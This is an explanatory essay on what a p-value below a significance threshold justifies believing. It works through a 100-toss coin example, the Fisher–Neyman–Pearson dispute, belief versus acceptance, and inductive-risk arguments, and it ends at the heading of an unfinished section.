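# What a p-value below a threshold licenses you to believe

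## What a significance test computes

A significance test compares data with what a hypothesis predicts, to decide whether they fit badly enough to reject the hypothesis. Researchers in medicine, psychology, biology and many other fields use such tests to judge whether a drug or a teaching method made a difference, or whether chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one they measured. The decision depends on the p-value, a number between 0 and 1. By a widespread convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant".

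The British statistician Ronald Fisher popularised p-values in a 1925 handbook for research workers. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a more formal procedure on the idea, with two competing hypotheses and known rates of error. Psychologists today often use what the textbook chapter *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* calls an imperfect hybrid of the two.

A result can be correctly labeled "statistically significant" even if the effect is not real or the theory behind the study is false, though many readers take the label to confirm one or both. A coin is a good example because anyone can calculate every number in the test exactly.

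### One hundred tosses

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is unfair, tosses it 100 times and counts 60 heads. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in only about 8% of such runs, so some departure from 50 is normal. The tester wants to know whether 60 is within the range a fair coin would ordinarily produce.

The tester needs a hypothesis precise enough to predict how much the results will vary by chance. "The coin is fair" is precise enough because it gives every toss a 50% chance of heads, while "the coin is biased" is too vague because it doesn't specify how biased. The hypothesis that a test assumes in order to compute a p-value is called the **null hypothesis**. In most research, it states that there is no difference between two groups or conditions. The tester also needs a **test statistic**, a single number that summarises the data for comparison with the prediction. Here it is the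 number of heads.

If the coin is fair and no toss influences another, all 2^100 possible sequences of heads and tails are equally probable. The probability of exactly *k* heads is then the number of sequences containing *k* heads, written C(100, *k*), divided by 2^100. From these probabilities the tester gets the **p-value**: the probability, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, give an informal definition to the same effect on behalf of the American Statistical Association. A coin could favour either side, so "at least as extreme as 60 heads" covers 60 or more heads and also 40 or fewer:

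p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2^100 ≈ 2 × 0.0284 ≈ 0.057

With 61 heads the same sum gives 2 × 0.0176, or about 0.035.

A p-value includes the probability of every result "at least as extreme" as the one observed, because the probability of the observed result alone would not show whether it was unusual. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, exactly 500 heads turns up only about 2.5% of the time, yet that result is no evidence that the coin is biased. Its probability is low because there are so many possible outcomes that each one is improbable.

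The tester chooses to count both ends of the range. A tester who cared only about a bias towards heads could run a one-sided test and count only results of 60 or more, which would halve the p-value to 0.028, below 0.05. Replacing the exact coin probabilities with the bell curve of the normal distribution also brings the p-value for 60 heads below 0.05, to 0.046, but a standard adjustment for whole-number counts raises it to 0.057. The University of Virginia Library's *Continuity Corrections: Imperfect Responses to Slight Problems* explains that such approximations saved time before computing power became widespread, and that they are fairly accurate but not exact. For most data the difference hardly matters, but for 60 heads out of 100 it determines whether the p-value falls below 0.05.

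The definition also includes the condition "and the test's other assumptions", which short versions tend to drop. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) argues that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind its calculation at once, including those about how the investigators collected the data and chose which analysis to present. A small p-value therefore does not show which assumption is wrong. For the coin, the assumptions include independent tosses and an honest count.

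### The threshold and the verdict

The **threshold**, written α (alpha), is the cut-off for p that the tester fixes in advance, commonly 0.05. The choice of 0.05 is only a convention, which the teaching page *Statistical Significance* traces to remarks such as Fisher's in 1926 that it is "convenient to draw the line" where either the effect is real or a coincidence has occurred of a kind that happens no more than once in twenty trials.

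When p falls below the threshold, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result "statistically significant". Greenland and colleagues stress that significance is a property of the test result, not of the effect or population under study, so it is a mistake to say that a test "detected" significance. The everyday sense of "significant" adds to the confusion. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* traces the statistical usage to a time when the word meant something closer to "indicated" than to "important".

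| Heads in 100 tosses | Exact two-sided p | Verdict at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | do not reject |
| 55 | 0.368 | do not reject |
| 59 | 0.089 | do not reject |
| 60 | 0.057 | do not reject |
| 61 | 0.035 | reject |
| 62 | 0.021 | reject |
| 65 | 0.004 | reject |

The test therefore rejects at 61 or more heads, or at 39 or fewer. A result of 61 heads would count as a finding in many journals and a result of 60 would not, although the two are almost the same evidence about the coin. *Hypothesis Testing* works through a problem with the same arithmetic but uses cut-offs of 60 and 40, which would reject a fair coin 5.7% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 5%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, because the number of heads is always a whole number.

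Equivalently, a p-value is the smallest threshold at which the test would still reject. Someone who had chosen α = 0.06 before tossing would have taken 60 heads as grounds to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The threshold belongs to the design of a study, before p is known, because a tester who picks it after seeing p can get whichever verdict they want. The same chapter warns that a researcher with p = 0.09 and a strong wish to publish may decide afterwards that a 10% error rate is acceptable.

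### Two kinds of error

A test can reject a null hypothesis that is true, called a **Type I error** or false positive, or fail to reject one that is false, called a **Type II error** or false negative. The **false positive rate** is how often a test rejects when the null is true. For the coin test, it is the probability that a fair coin gives 61 or more heads or 39 or fewer, which is about 3.5%.

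The other error, a false negative, has no single rate because a coin can be unfair by different amounts, so the tester has to specify an effect size. **Power** is how often a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of that size exists, and the false negative rate is one minus the power.

| True chance of heads | Test rejects | Test does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (null true) | 3.5% | 96.5% |
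| 55% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 60% | 46% | 54% |
| 70% | 98% | 2% |

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time averages 60 heads, one short of the threshold, so the test fails to reject slightly more often than not. This is why the 46% is lower than people expect for a coin that sounds badly unfair. Failing to reject is therefore weak ground for calling a coin fair. *Hypothesis Testing* compares the procedure to a criminal trial with the null hypothesis as defendant: the rules are designed to keep false convictions rare, but they don't similarly guarantee that the guilty will be convicted.

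With 200 tosses, the test's power against the 60% coin rises to about 79%, while its false positive rate is about 4%, just under the threshold. As *Statistical Significance* notes, collecting more data raises the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis and leaves the chance of rejecting a true one at about α. Lowering the threshold makes false positives less likely, but it also reduces power unless the sample grows too.

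### The range of coins the data do not reject

The tester could use the same 100 tosses to test any other value for the chance of heads, such as 55%. Testing every possible value this way produces a **confidence interval**, the range of effect sizes that the test would not reject at the matching threshold. An **effect size** is how large a difference is, as opposed to how surprising it is under the null. For the coin, it is the distance between the true chance of heads and 50%.

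At the 5% threshold, with 2.5% for each tail, 60 heads in 100 tosses give an interval from 49.7% to 69.7%, and 61 heads give one from 50.7% to 70.6%. The first interval just includes a fair coin and the second just excludes it, so the verdicts differ even though the two sets of tosses support almost identical conclusions. Failing to reject a fair coin after 60 heads is little reason to believe the coin is fair, because a coin that lands heads 69% of the time would not be rejected either. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the share of heads is the same, but the interval narrows to about 57% to 63%.

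Neyman designed these intervals so that, if testers keep computing 95% intervals and all the assumptions hold, about 95% of them will contain the true value. The 95% describes the method over many uses, and Greenland and colleagues warn against attaching it to any one interval, which either contains the true value or does not. For coin-like data, R Documentation's *Exact Binomial Test*, a manual page for a widely used statistics program, documents intervals with a guaranteed confidence level of at least the stated one. Whole-number counts cannot hit the target exactly, so the exact method errs on the cautious side, which also explains the 3.5%.

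### What p-values look like when nothing is going on

If 10,000 people each tossed a fair coin 100 times and computed a p-value, their p-values would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 rather than cluster near 1, even though the coins are fair.

A p-value is the share of results, under the null hypothesis, that are at least as extreme as the one observed. If the null is true, the observed result is a random draw from that same set of possible results, so it has a one in ten chance of landing among the most extreme tenth and a one in a hundred chance of landing among the most extreme hundredth. The probability that p ≤ *a* therefore equals *a* for every *a* between 0 and 1, which means that p is uniformly distributed. *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* notes that in studies of an effect that does not exist, values around 0.98 turn up as often as values around 0.08.

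The chapter adds that this holds exactly only when the test statistic varies continuously. With a count of heads, which is discrete, the rejection rate is close to the threshold but never exceeds it. One hundred tosses can yield only 51 different p-values, with none between 0.035 and 0.057, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects 3.5% of fair coins. The rate is 8.9% at a threshold of 0.10 and 19.3% at 0.20.

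A real effect shifts the distribution of p-values towards zero. The same chapter simulates 100,000 studies, each comparing the IQ scores of two groups of 71 people, with true averages of 100 and 105 and a standard deviation (the spread of individual scores) of 15. Half of the studies give p below 0.05. Small p-values are more common when an effect exists than when none does, which is the only reason to pay attention to them. They still occur when the null hypothesis is true, at a rate the tester sets by choosing α.

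### Four claims

People who read that a result is significant often treat four different claims as one. Suppose the coin came up heads 61 times, and the tester suspected that its maker had weighted it.

1. **The p-value fell below the threshold.** The test gave p = 0.035, and the threshold was 0.05.
2. **The test rejects the null hypothesis.** The verdict on "this coin is fair" is "reject".
3. **The null hypothesis is false.** The true chance of heads, with this coin and this way of tossing it, differs from 50%.
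4. **The research hypothesis is true.** The maker weighted the coin. The **research hypothesis** is the substantive claim that the investigator wants to support, and it contains more than the falsity of the null.

Claim 2 follows from claim 1 by convention. The tester adopted a rule before the first toss, so once p comes out at 0.035, the verdict requires no further information about the coin. Later discoveries about the metal would not change the fact that the rejection occurred.

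Claim 3 is about the coin, and the rule does not guarantee that it is true. Among the 10,000 people with fair coins, about 350 will see 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer. For each of them, claims 1 and 2 are true and claim 3 is false, even though their arithmetic is correct. Someone who tossed a biased coin could get the same count, so a single test cannot distinguish the two cases. The p-value of 0.035 is also not the probability that the coin is fair, because the calculation assumes that it is.

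Claim 4 can fail even when claim 3 holds. A practised thrower who catches the coin in the hand can make a perfectly balanced coin favour heads. The chance of heads in those tosses would differ from 50%, so rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct even though the maker had not biased the coin. *Hypothesis Testing* describes an imagined study of clairvoyance in which 100 people each guess which side of a hidden card faces up, and 62 guess correctly, for a p-value of 0.021. If the participants could see the card reflected in a window, they really would guess better than chance, and the null hypothesis would be false even though nobody was clairvoyant.

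The textbook chapter *Binomial Test* makes a similar point with a pigeon that sorts round shapes from angular ones and gets 65 out of 100 right. A fair coin would get at least 65 right only 0.18% of the time. The chapter remarks that "the answer is not about the pigeon", because the calculation describes what a coin can do. Whether the result shows that the pigeon recognises shapes, rather than some other cue that goes with them, depends on how the experimenter arranged the trials.

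Claim 4 implies claim 3, which is the reverse of how readers usually reason. If the maker weighted the coin to favour heads, the chance of heads is not 50%. But claim 3 does not imply claims 1 and 2. If the weighting makes the coin land heads 60% of the time, a test of 100 tosses fails to detect it in 54% of attempts. In those cases the p-value is above the threshold and the tester does not reject the hypothesis of a 50% chance, even though the tester's suspicion was correct.

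## Rejecting a hypothesis and believing it false

A tester who sees 61 heads and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair has applied a rule. Whether the tester should also believe the coin is unfair is a separate question, and the inventors of the tests disagreed about it. Fisher thought a small p-value gave a person reason to disbelieve the null hypothesis. Neyman thought a rejection determined what to do next but implied nothing about what to believe. They argued from the 1930s until Fisher died in 1962, and most people who use significance tests today learned a blend of the two positions from textbooks that seldom mention the argument.

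### Fisher: a small p-value is evidence

When p is small, Fisher wrote, "Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true" (quoted in Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003, *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*). He took the p-value to measure how much reason the data give for disbelieving the null hypothesis, so a p-value of 0.001 was stronger evidence against it than 0.04. He considered this doubt objective because anyone could check the calculation.

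Fisher's two-way choice is valid. After 61 heads, either the coin is fair and gave a result at least as lopsided as one that fair coins give 3.5% of the time, or one of the assumptions behind the calculation is false. But the rarity of the result is not enough to decide between them. Someone who buys one ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly not win, yet when a person does win, nobody concludes that the winner probably had no ticket, because winning without one is impossible. A result that is rare under a hypothesis counts against it only if some rival hypothesis makes the result less rare. For the coin, one such rival is that it lands heads 60% of the time, which would produce exactly 61 heads about 8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a fair coin.

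Fisher never wrote an alternative hypothesis into his tests, but Neyman thought Fisher relied on one anyway. In lectures published in 1952, Neyman said that anyone who devises a good test must have some alternative in mind, perhaps without noticing. The coin test supports his claim. It treats 61 heads as more extreme than 50 because testers expect a biased coin to push the count away from 50.

Fisher also asked for more than one small p-value. In 1926 he wrote that a scientific fact counts as established only when a properly designed experiment "rarely fails to give this level of significance". By that standard, experiments of 100 tosses could not establish that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, because more than half of them would fail to reach significance even if it did.

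### Neyman and Pearson: a test is a rule for acting

Neyman and Pearson instead wanted a rule for using data to choose between two actions, such as shipping a batch of screws or scrapping it. Any such rule will sometimes lead to the wrong action, so the tester decides in advance how often that may happen when the null hypothesis is true, then looks for the test with the most power within that limit. Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that people who follow such rules can expect that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". They made no such claim about any single hypothesis, and they doubted that a test based on probability could, by itself, provide valuable evidence for or against one.

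Neyman wrote in a 1950 textbook that rejecting a hypothesis H means that the rule prescribes one action instead of another, and "does not imply that we believe that H is false" (quoted in Lehmann 1995, *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*). He called this "inductive behavior" to distinguish it from the inductive reasoning that Fisher claimed to do.

People do act against their beliefs. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), Neyman says that he buys accident insurance when he flies, even though he is firmly convinced that the aeroplane will not crash, because the consequences of a crash would be so serious.

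Neyman compared rules by tabulating how often each would prescribe each action under every possible state of the world. For a polio vaccine, the table would show how often a rule leads to mass vaccination when the vaccine is toxic, and how often it leads to abandoning a vaccine that protects 95% of children. The earlier table of the coin test's rejection rates has this form. For Neyman, those frequencies are everything there is to know about the rule. Etz points out in an essay on the different kinds of test that once the tester has adopted a threshold of 0.05, p = 0.04 and p = 0.001 lead to the same verdict and mean the same thing.

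### The mouse example

Neyman's 1957 paper takes its main example from Fisher's handbook. A breeder, Wachter, crossed mice that differed in two inherited traits, fur color (black or brown) and coat pattern (solid or patchy, called "piebald"), so the young came in four types. Wachter made the crosses in four ways, which gives a table of sixteen counts, one for each type of young from each kind of mating.

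Fisher reasoned that if the four types merely differed in how well they survived, each should make up the same share of the young in every kind of mating. He took equal shares across the matings as his null hypothesis. His test statistic, chi-square, measures how far the sixteen observed counts are from the counts expected under that hypothesis. To calculate it, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each cell, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The table has 9 degrees of freedom, because the row and column totals leave only nine of the sixteen counts free to vary. If the null hypothesis is true, chi-square averages 9 and exceeds 21.67 about one time in a hundred. Wachter's mice gave 21.832, for a p-value of about 0.009.

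Fisher wrote that P was less than .01, and "therefore the departures from proportionality are not fortuitous". He put the discrepancy down to an exceptional number of brown piebalds in one series of matings. Neyman objected to the "therefore". Laid out as an argument, Fisher's passage runs:

1. If the proportions are the same in all four matings, chi-square exceeds 21.67 about 1% of the time.
2. In this experiment, chi-square was 21.832.
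3. Therefore the proportions are not the same in all four matings.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, since equal proportions would still produce such a table in about one of every hundred experiments. No further calculation can rule this out. A smaller p-value would only make it rarer.

Since Fisher could not have deduced the conclusion, Neyman said that Fisher had instead taken a "calculated risk". He had decided to behave as though the departures were real, at least until new experiments came in. Neyman called this decision an act of will and held that every piece of research ends with one. The scientist imagines some hypotheses, deduces their consequences, compares those with the data, and then chooses what to do. In Neyman's own work on the distribution of galaxies, his group had more or less abandoned a model because it fitted the photographs poorly, then decided to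 give it another chance with a modified account of the observational errors. He wrote "an act of will!" in brackets after each of these decisions.

Neyman wrongly presumed that Fisher, in calling the departures real, was adopting the hypothesis that the four types of mouse differ in survival. As Fisher set up the test, differences in survival alone would leave the proportions equal across matings, so the null hypothesis already allowed for them. Rejecting it is evidence that something varied from one kind of mating to another. Neyman had moved from "the null hypothesis is false" to an explanation that the test did not support.

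His logical point holds despite the slip. But Fisher claimed to reason inductively, from a sample to something wider, and never said that the conclusion followed deductively. Neyman replied that nobody had given "inductive reasoning" a clear meaning. The question is whether evidence can make a belief more reasonable without entailing it. Neyman's own aeroplane example suggests that it can. He was firmly convinced that the flight would be safe, though he had neither deduced this nor willed himself to believe it. His conviction presumably came from what he knew of air travel. The insurance policy shows that action can depart from belief, but it gives no reason to think that data have no bearing on belief.

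Neyman's second complaint was about Fisher's remark that once a deviation was clearly significant, it made no practical difference whether P was .01 or .000001. Neyman thought this far too automatic, and here the two men seem to swap roles. He wanted the threshold to vary with the problem, perhaps 0.001 where a false rejection would do grave harm, and 0.02 or 0.05 where a strict threshold would make the test miss too much. With the earlier coin, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the cut-off from 61 heads to 64 and cuts the test's power against a 60% coin from 46% to about 24%.

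Neyman found the same automatic reasoning when Fisher did not reject a hypothesis. For 33 families of *Gammarus*, a shrimp-like crustacean with black or red eyes, Fisher tested whether all the families had the same ratio of the two colours. Chi-square was 35.620 on 32 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.3, and Fisher concluded that the families effectively all agreed. Neyman wanted to know first how often the test would miss differences large enough to matter. If it would miss them often, he said, the experiment was too small to justify a definite conclusion either way.

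### Knowledge or decisions

Fisher had already attacked this way of thinking in a 1955 paper. Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018), a page on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, reproduces his summary, which attributes the attempt to turn significance tests into decision procedures to "several misapprehensions". He granted that rules of the Neyman–Pearson kind suit quality control, where a factory inspects batch after batch, but denied that they describe science.

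One of his reasons was that decisions are final, while the opinion a scientist forms from a significance test is open to revision. Another was that nobody can work out how much harm an error in a scientific finding will do, because the author cannot foresee how people will use the finding. A manufacturer knows what a bad batch of screws costs, but a geneticist who publishes a result about mice cannot know who will rely on it, or for what.

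Fisher made a further objection in his lecture *The Nature of Probability* (Fisher, 1958). A gambler about to stake money on a die wants to know about the next throw. Fisher complained that the gambler learns nothing about that throw from a definition of probability based on what happens as the number of throws goes to infinity. He was criticizing a definition, but his objection also applies to tests. A 5% error rate describes all the uses of a rule, but the person holding one coin wants to know about that coin.

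In the same lecture he contrasted deduction with inductive reasoning. A mathematician can prove a theorem from three axioms and ignore the others, because they can't undo the proof. Someone reasoning from data has to consider all the available information, since one more fact can change the conclusion. For example, learning that the person tossing the coin was practised would leave the rejection valid but change the explanation of the extra heads.

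Neyman did not follow his own doctrine. Lehmann, a statistician in the same Berkeley department, found that in a 1961 paper on clusters of galaxies Neyman and three co-authors reported "strong evidence" that at least some clusters were unstable, and put the chance of error in saying so at less than one in a hundred. In effect, they were telling readers what to think. Lehmann concluded that Neyman had gone too far in denying that a test result has any bearing on knowledge. In partial defence of Neyman, he added that experiments usually do lead to decisions, if only about whether to publish.

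The theory's two founders disagreed about what a rejection means, and Pearson was never as strict as Neyman. In his 1955 reply to Fisher, Pearson wrote that the mathematics should fit with ordinary rational thought and that there need not be one best way to do this. He also said that the supposed heresy Fisher blamed on Neyman had started with Pearson himself. Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson did not hold the accept-or-reject picture that most critics of the theory attack, and that one can control error rates without it. She connects this idea with how severely a test has probed a claim.

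Scholars still disagree about how deep the division is. Hubbard and Bayarri regard Fisher's p-value and Neyman and Pearson's α as incompatible, because p is evidence that depends on the data and α is an error rate that the tester fixes before seeing the data. On her blog, Mayo calls this a mythical history that contributes to today's confusion about tests. She notes that Neyman himself used power after seeing the data, to ask when a failure to reject is evidence that an effect is small. Both sides can do the same arithmetic on the 61 heads, but they disagree about whether a property of the method, known in advance, can also support a conclusion about the particular case.

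### How textbooks merged the two

According to *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice*, researchers in the social and behavioural sciences combined parts of Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's theory into one procedure from the 1950s. The procedure takes the alternative hypothesis from Neyman and Pearson and the emphasis on trying to reject the null from Fisher. According to the tutorial *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, most versions follow Neyman and Pearson in procedure and Fisher in philosophy.

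A textbook passage by Siegel and Castellan, one of several that Etz collects, combines a Neyman–Pearson rule with Fisher's reasoning. The rule is to reject the null hypothesis if the test statistic falls in the region of rejection. The passage justifies this by saying, as Fisher did, that either the null hypothesis is false or a rare event has happened. Students therefore learn a mechanical rule for rejecting the hypothesis and a reason to treat the rejection as evidence against it. The textbook's procedure leaves out Neyman's warning that rejecting a hypothesis does not imply believing it false, and Fisher's demand that the experiment rarely fail to give a significant result.

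The merged procedure also drops parts of the Neyman–Pearson method. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* describes researchers who set the null hypothesis at zero effect and never say how large an effect they expect. Without a stated effect they cannot calculate power, which Neyman and Pearson thought essential. They reject mechanically at 0.05, but then read a very small p as especially strong evidence, an interpretation that has no place in the Neyman–Pearson method. They also treat a finding as fact once p is below the threshold.

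Students get little help noticing any of this. Kingston, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?*, searched nine psychology statistics textbooks for 41 terms connected with the nature of knowledge and read about a page around each hit. They found no explicit link between statistics and epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. Five of the books do caution that a researcher can never prove the null hypothesis true, and one tells students to report "evidence for an effect" instead of an effect. Still, Kingston and colleagues cite an earlier survey of published articles in which about one in five treated a significant finding as absolute proof that an effect exists.

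### Belief and acceptance

Fisher and Neyman argued as if a tester must either change their mind or merely act, but philosophers have since described an attitude in between. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and **acceptance** as a policy of taking a claim as a premise for some purpose, which does not require believing the claim. A defence lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that the client is innocent, whether or not the lawyer believes it.

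Acceptance and belief differ in ways that matter for testing. People can decide to accept that a coin is biased because a rule tells them to, but they cannot decide to believe it. Acceptance also depends on context, so a researcher may accept that a drug works when planning a larger trial but not when prescribing it. And a person can be more or less confident in a belief, while acceptance has no natural degrees.

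Neyman's "act of will" describes acceptance almost exactly, since a person can choose to accept a hypothesis and withdraw that acceptance after the next experiment. Fisher's "disbelief" is more like a belief, and it grows stronger as p shrinks. Some of their dispute goes away if a rejection is a reason to accept, for certain purposes, that the null hypothesis is false, and the p-value is one consideration among several in deciding how confident to be. They would still disagree about how much confidence a given p-value justifies, which no definition of acceptance can settle.

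Isaac Levi argued in the early 1960s that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it. A person can bet on a horse because the odds are good without accepting that it will win. In Levi's view, scientists can accept a claim as true in pursuit of knowledge itself, risking error to gain information. Neyman, by contrast, used "accepting a hypothesis" to mean only taking an action.

### A thousand rejections

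Suppose someone ignores these distinctions and believes that the null hypothesis is false whenever a test rejects it at the 5% threshold. If they collect 1,000 rejections over a career, they will believe 1,000 separate claims.

They also know that a test can reject a true null hypothesis. Suppose the 1,000 rejections came from a few thousand tests, and the null hypothesis was true in only 100 of those tests. Each of the 100 had a 5% chance of producing a rejection. If the tests were independent, the chance that none of them did is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So the person has excellent reason to believe that at least one of the 1,000 rejections is a mistake. This belief and the 1,000 beliefs that each rejected hypothesis is false cannot all be true, even though the person followed the rule and reasoned correctly about the tests.

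Two puzzles in philosophy have this structure. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes anything that probable will believe of each ticket that it will lose and, combining these beliefs, that no ticket will win, despite knowing that one will. In the preface paradox, from a 1965 paper by David Makinson, an author checks and believes every statement in a book, then writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors. The author seems reasonable but holds beliefs that cannot all be true.

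The contradiction arises only if we assume both that high probability is enough for belief and that someone who believes several things should believe them all together. Kyburg kept the first assumption but gave up the second, so on his view a person may believe that each rejection is right and still decline to believe that all of them are. Others give up the first assumption and treat high probability as a reason for confidence short of outright belief.

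A conclusion that depends on many rejections is less certain than each rejection taken singly. Suppose each of 20 independent findings has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a theory that needs every one of them probably rests on at least one error. The 95% is itself generous, because a p-value below 0.05 does not guarantee it, as the next section shows.

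The puzzles also differ in the grounds for each belief, which matters for a single test. The book's author has particular grounds for each statement, but nothing distinguishes a lottery ticket from the other 999. Many people are reluctant to say flatly that a ticket will lose, even when they would bet on its losing at long odds. If we know only that p was below 0.05, a rejection is like the ticket, since a mistaken rejection would look the same. A rejection backed by a repeat of the experiment and a worked-out mechanism is closer to a statement in the book.

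Someone who accepts the rejections without believing them avoids contradiction. A laboratory that screens thousands of compounds and sends 1,000 on to a second round of tests knows that some of those 1,000 do nothing. It can still treat each one as worth testing again without relying on the claim that all 1,000 work. Neyman's description is right in this case.

### The cost of being wrong

If rejection is a decision to accept something, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner, an American philosopher, argued in 1953 that this makes scientists judges of value. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, a critique of the argument, give his own formulation. It can be put in four steps:

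1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. "No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified", so accepting one always carries a risk of error.
3. The scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical matter.

Rudner argued that we would demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

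Suppose that acting on a false rejection causes a loss of L₁ and failing to act on a real effect causes a loss of L₂. Acting has the lower expected loss when the probability that the null hypothesis is true is less than L₂ / (L₁ + L₂). This cut-off is 50% if the losses are equal, 5% if L₁ is 19 times L₂, and 0.1% if L₁ is 999 times L₂. Because the cut-off applies to the probability that the null hypothesis is true, not to p, a 19-to-1 ratio of losses does not justify α = 0.05.

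Heather Douglas later applied Rudner's point, now known as the argument from inductive risk, to animal studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. A lenient significance threshold produces more false alarms, and so more needless regulation that industry pays for, while a strict one misses more real cancer risks, which harms the public. Douglas argues that any choice of threshold favours one of these outcomes, so toxicologists should weigh the consequences openly.

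Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying his first premise, that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey argued that they need only report how probable each hypothesis is, and the people who have to act can then consider how bad each possible mistake would be for them. For example, the evidence that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for use on laboratory animals but not on children. A single verdict of "accepted" would then be wrong for the children, whereas a reported probability could guide both decisions. Fisher had made a related point when he said that nobody can foresee the uses of a finding, but he drew a different conclusion from it and distrusted probabilities attached to hypotheses.

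Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability without accepting the hypothesis. He said that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey held that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about that degree. This seems right for a person's own confidence, since someone can be fairly sure of rain without holding any theory about how sure they are. It works less well for a published number, because researchers must choose which data to trust and which model to use before they can calculate it.

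Jeffrey's advice also calls for the probability of a hypothesis given the data, which a significance test does not supply. Calculating it requires a prior probability, meaning how probable the hypothesis was before the data came in. Neyman accepted priors when the problem itself implies them, but he objected to authors who invent priors and impose them on everyone else.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç object to Rudner on different grounds. They argue that a significance threshold governs whether to accept a piece of evidence, for instance that patients in two groups of a trial really fared differently, but that scientists decide whether to accept a theory, such as that smoking causes cancer, by combining many kinds of evidence and ruling out other explanations. They grant that any conclusion may be mistaken, but deny that scientists should therefore use social values to manage that risk. Disagreements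 about values are harder to resolve than disagreements about data. In the dioxin case, the studies were too small to distinguish between the competing models, and larger samples would have addressed the scientific question directly.

That last reply is persuasive where larger samples are possible, but Douglas's toxicologists had to report on the studies they had. A regulator who waits for better studies is in effect acting on one answer in the meantime. The objection to Rudner is therefore stronger for a basic claim about nature that nobody needs to act on soon than for advice to a government with a deadline.

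### A defence of yes-or-no claims

If confidence should vary smoothly with the p-value, why do researchers announce verdicts at all? *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims* (Tunç, Tunç and Lakens, 2023) offers a rare explicit defence of the practice. It starts from Karl Popper's view that theories can be refuted but never proved. Refuting a theory requires an accepted statement that contradicts it. Suppose a theory entails that a weighted coin and an ordinary coin will land heads equally often. A p-value of 0.01 does not contradict the theory, because two coins with the same chance of heads would produce a p-value that low about one time in a hundred. Some rule has to turn the p-value into a statement that does contradict it, such as "these coins land heads at different rates".

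A hypothesis test with a threshold fixed in advance is a rule for producing what Tunç and colleagues call quasibasic statements. By this they mean singular facts that researchers accept tentatively and can use to support or refute a theory. They add that critics can contest a flat claim more easily than a statement like "the data were somewhat surprising." They speculate that the near-universal 5% threshold helped criticism by giving everyone the same starting point.

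This defence of acceptance does not require anyone to believe the null hypothesis false. It is consistent with Neyman's point about the mice, since the claim rests on an agreed decision and cannot be deduced from the p-value. It is also partly consistent with Fisher's view, because the claims stay provisional. Etz, who holds that p-values never measure evidence, could accept this much as a description of what a decision rule does. He would still reject the rule, since he thinks the Neyman–Pearson procedure leads to absurd results.

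One objection to a fixed threshold is that 60 heads and 61 heads are almost identical evidence but lead to opposite conclusions. A defender can answer that any threshold will separate some similar cases, and that anyone in doubt can toss the coin again. This answer holds as long as people do toss it again, and treat the first result as no more than a reason to do so.

Critics can also doubt that a claim needs a yes-or-no verdict to be open to criticism. If a researcher reports that the chance of heads lies between 50.7% and 70.6%, the next 1,000 tosses can contradict that report, and critics can see how large the bias might be. A yes-or-no claim leaves out the size. *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* says that a test supports an ordinal claim, that one condition scored higher than another, without quantifying the gap. The argument about refutation is harder to answer, because anyone who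 wants to say that a theory has failed still has to decide how far an estimate must be from the prediction, and that decision sets a threshold.

The most serious difficulty is with the word "tentatively". The defence works for researchers who fix the threshold in advance and drop the claim when better data go against it. The articles that treated significance as absolute proof suggest that many do neither. Tunç and colleagues reply that misuse is no reason to give up a practice when nothing else serves its functions. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't protect readers who can't tell whether a paper's authors followed it.

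Statisticians who oppose sorting results into significant and non-significant call the habit "dichotomania". In an August 2026 talk published by the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026), the speaker asked what had changed in the ten years since Wasserstein and Lazar's statement and what still needed to change. One principle in that statement is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Tunç and colleagues could agree, because in their scheme the test's verdict is a single premise, which other evidence can outweigh. A reader who sees only the words "statistically significant" still has to find the other premises.

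## Why p = 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of being wrong

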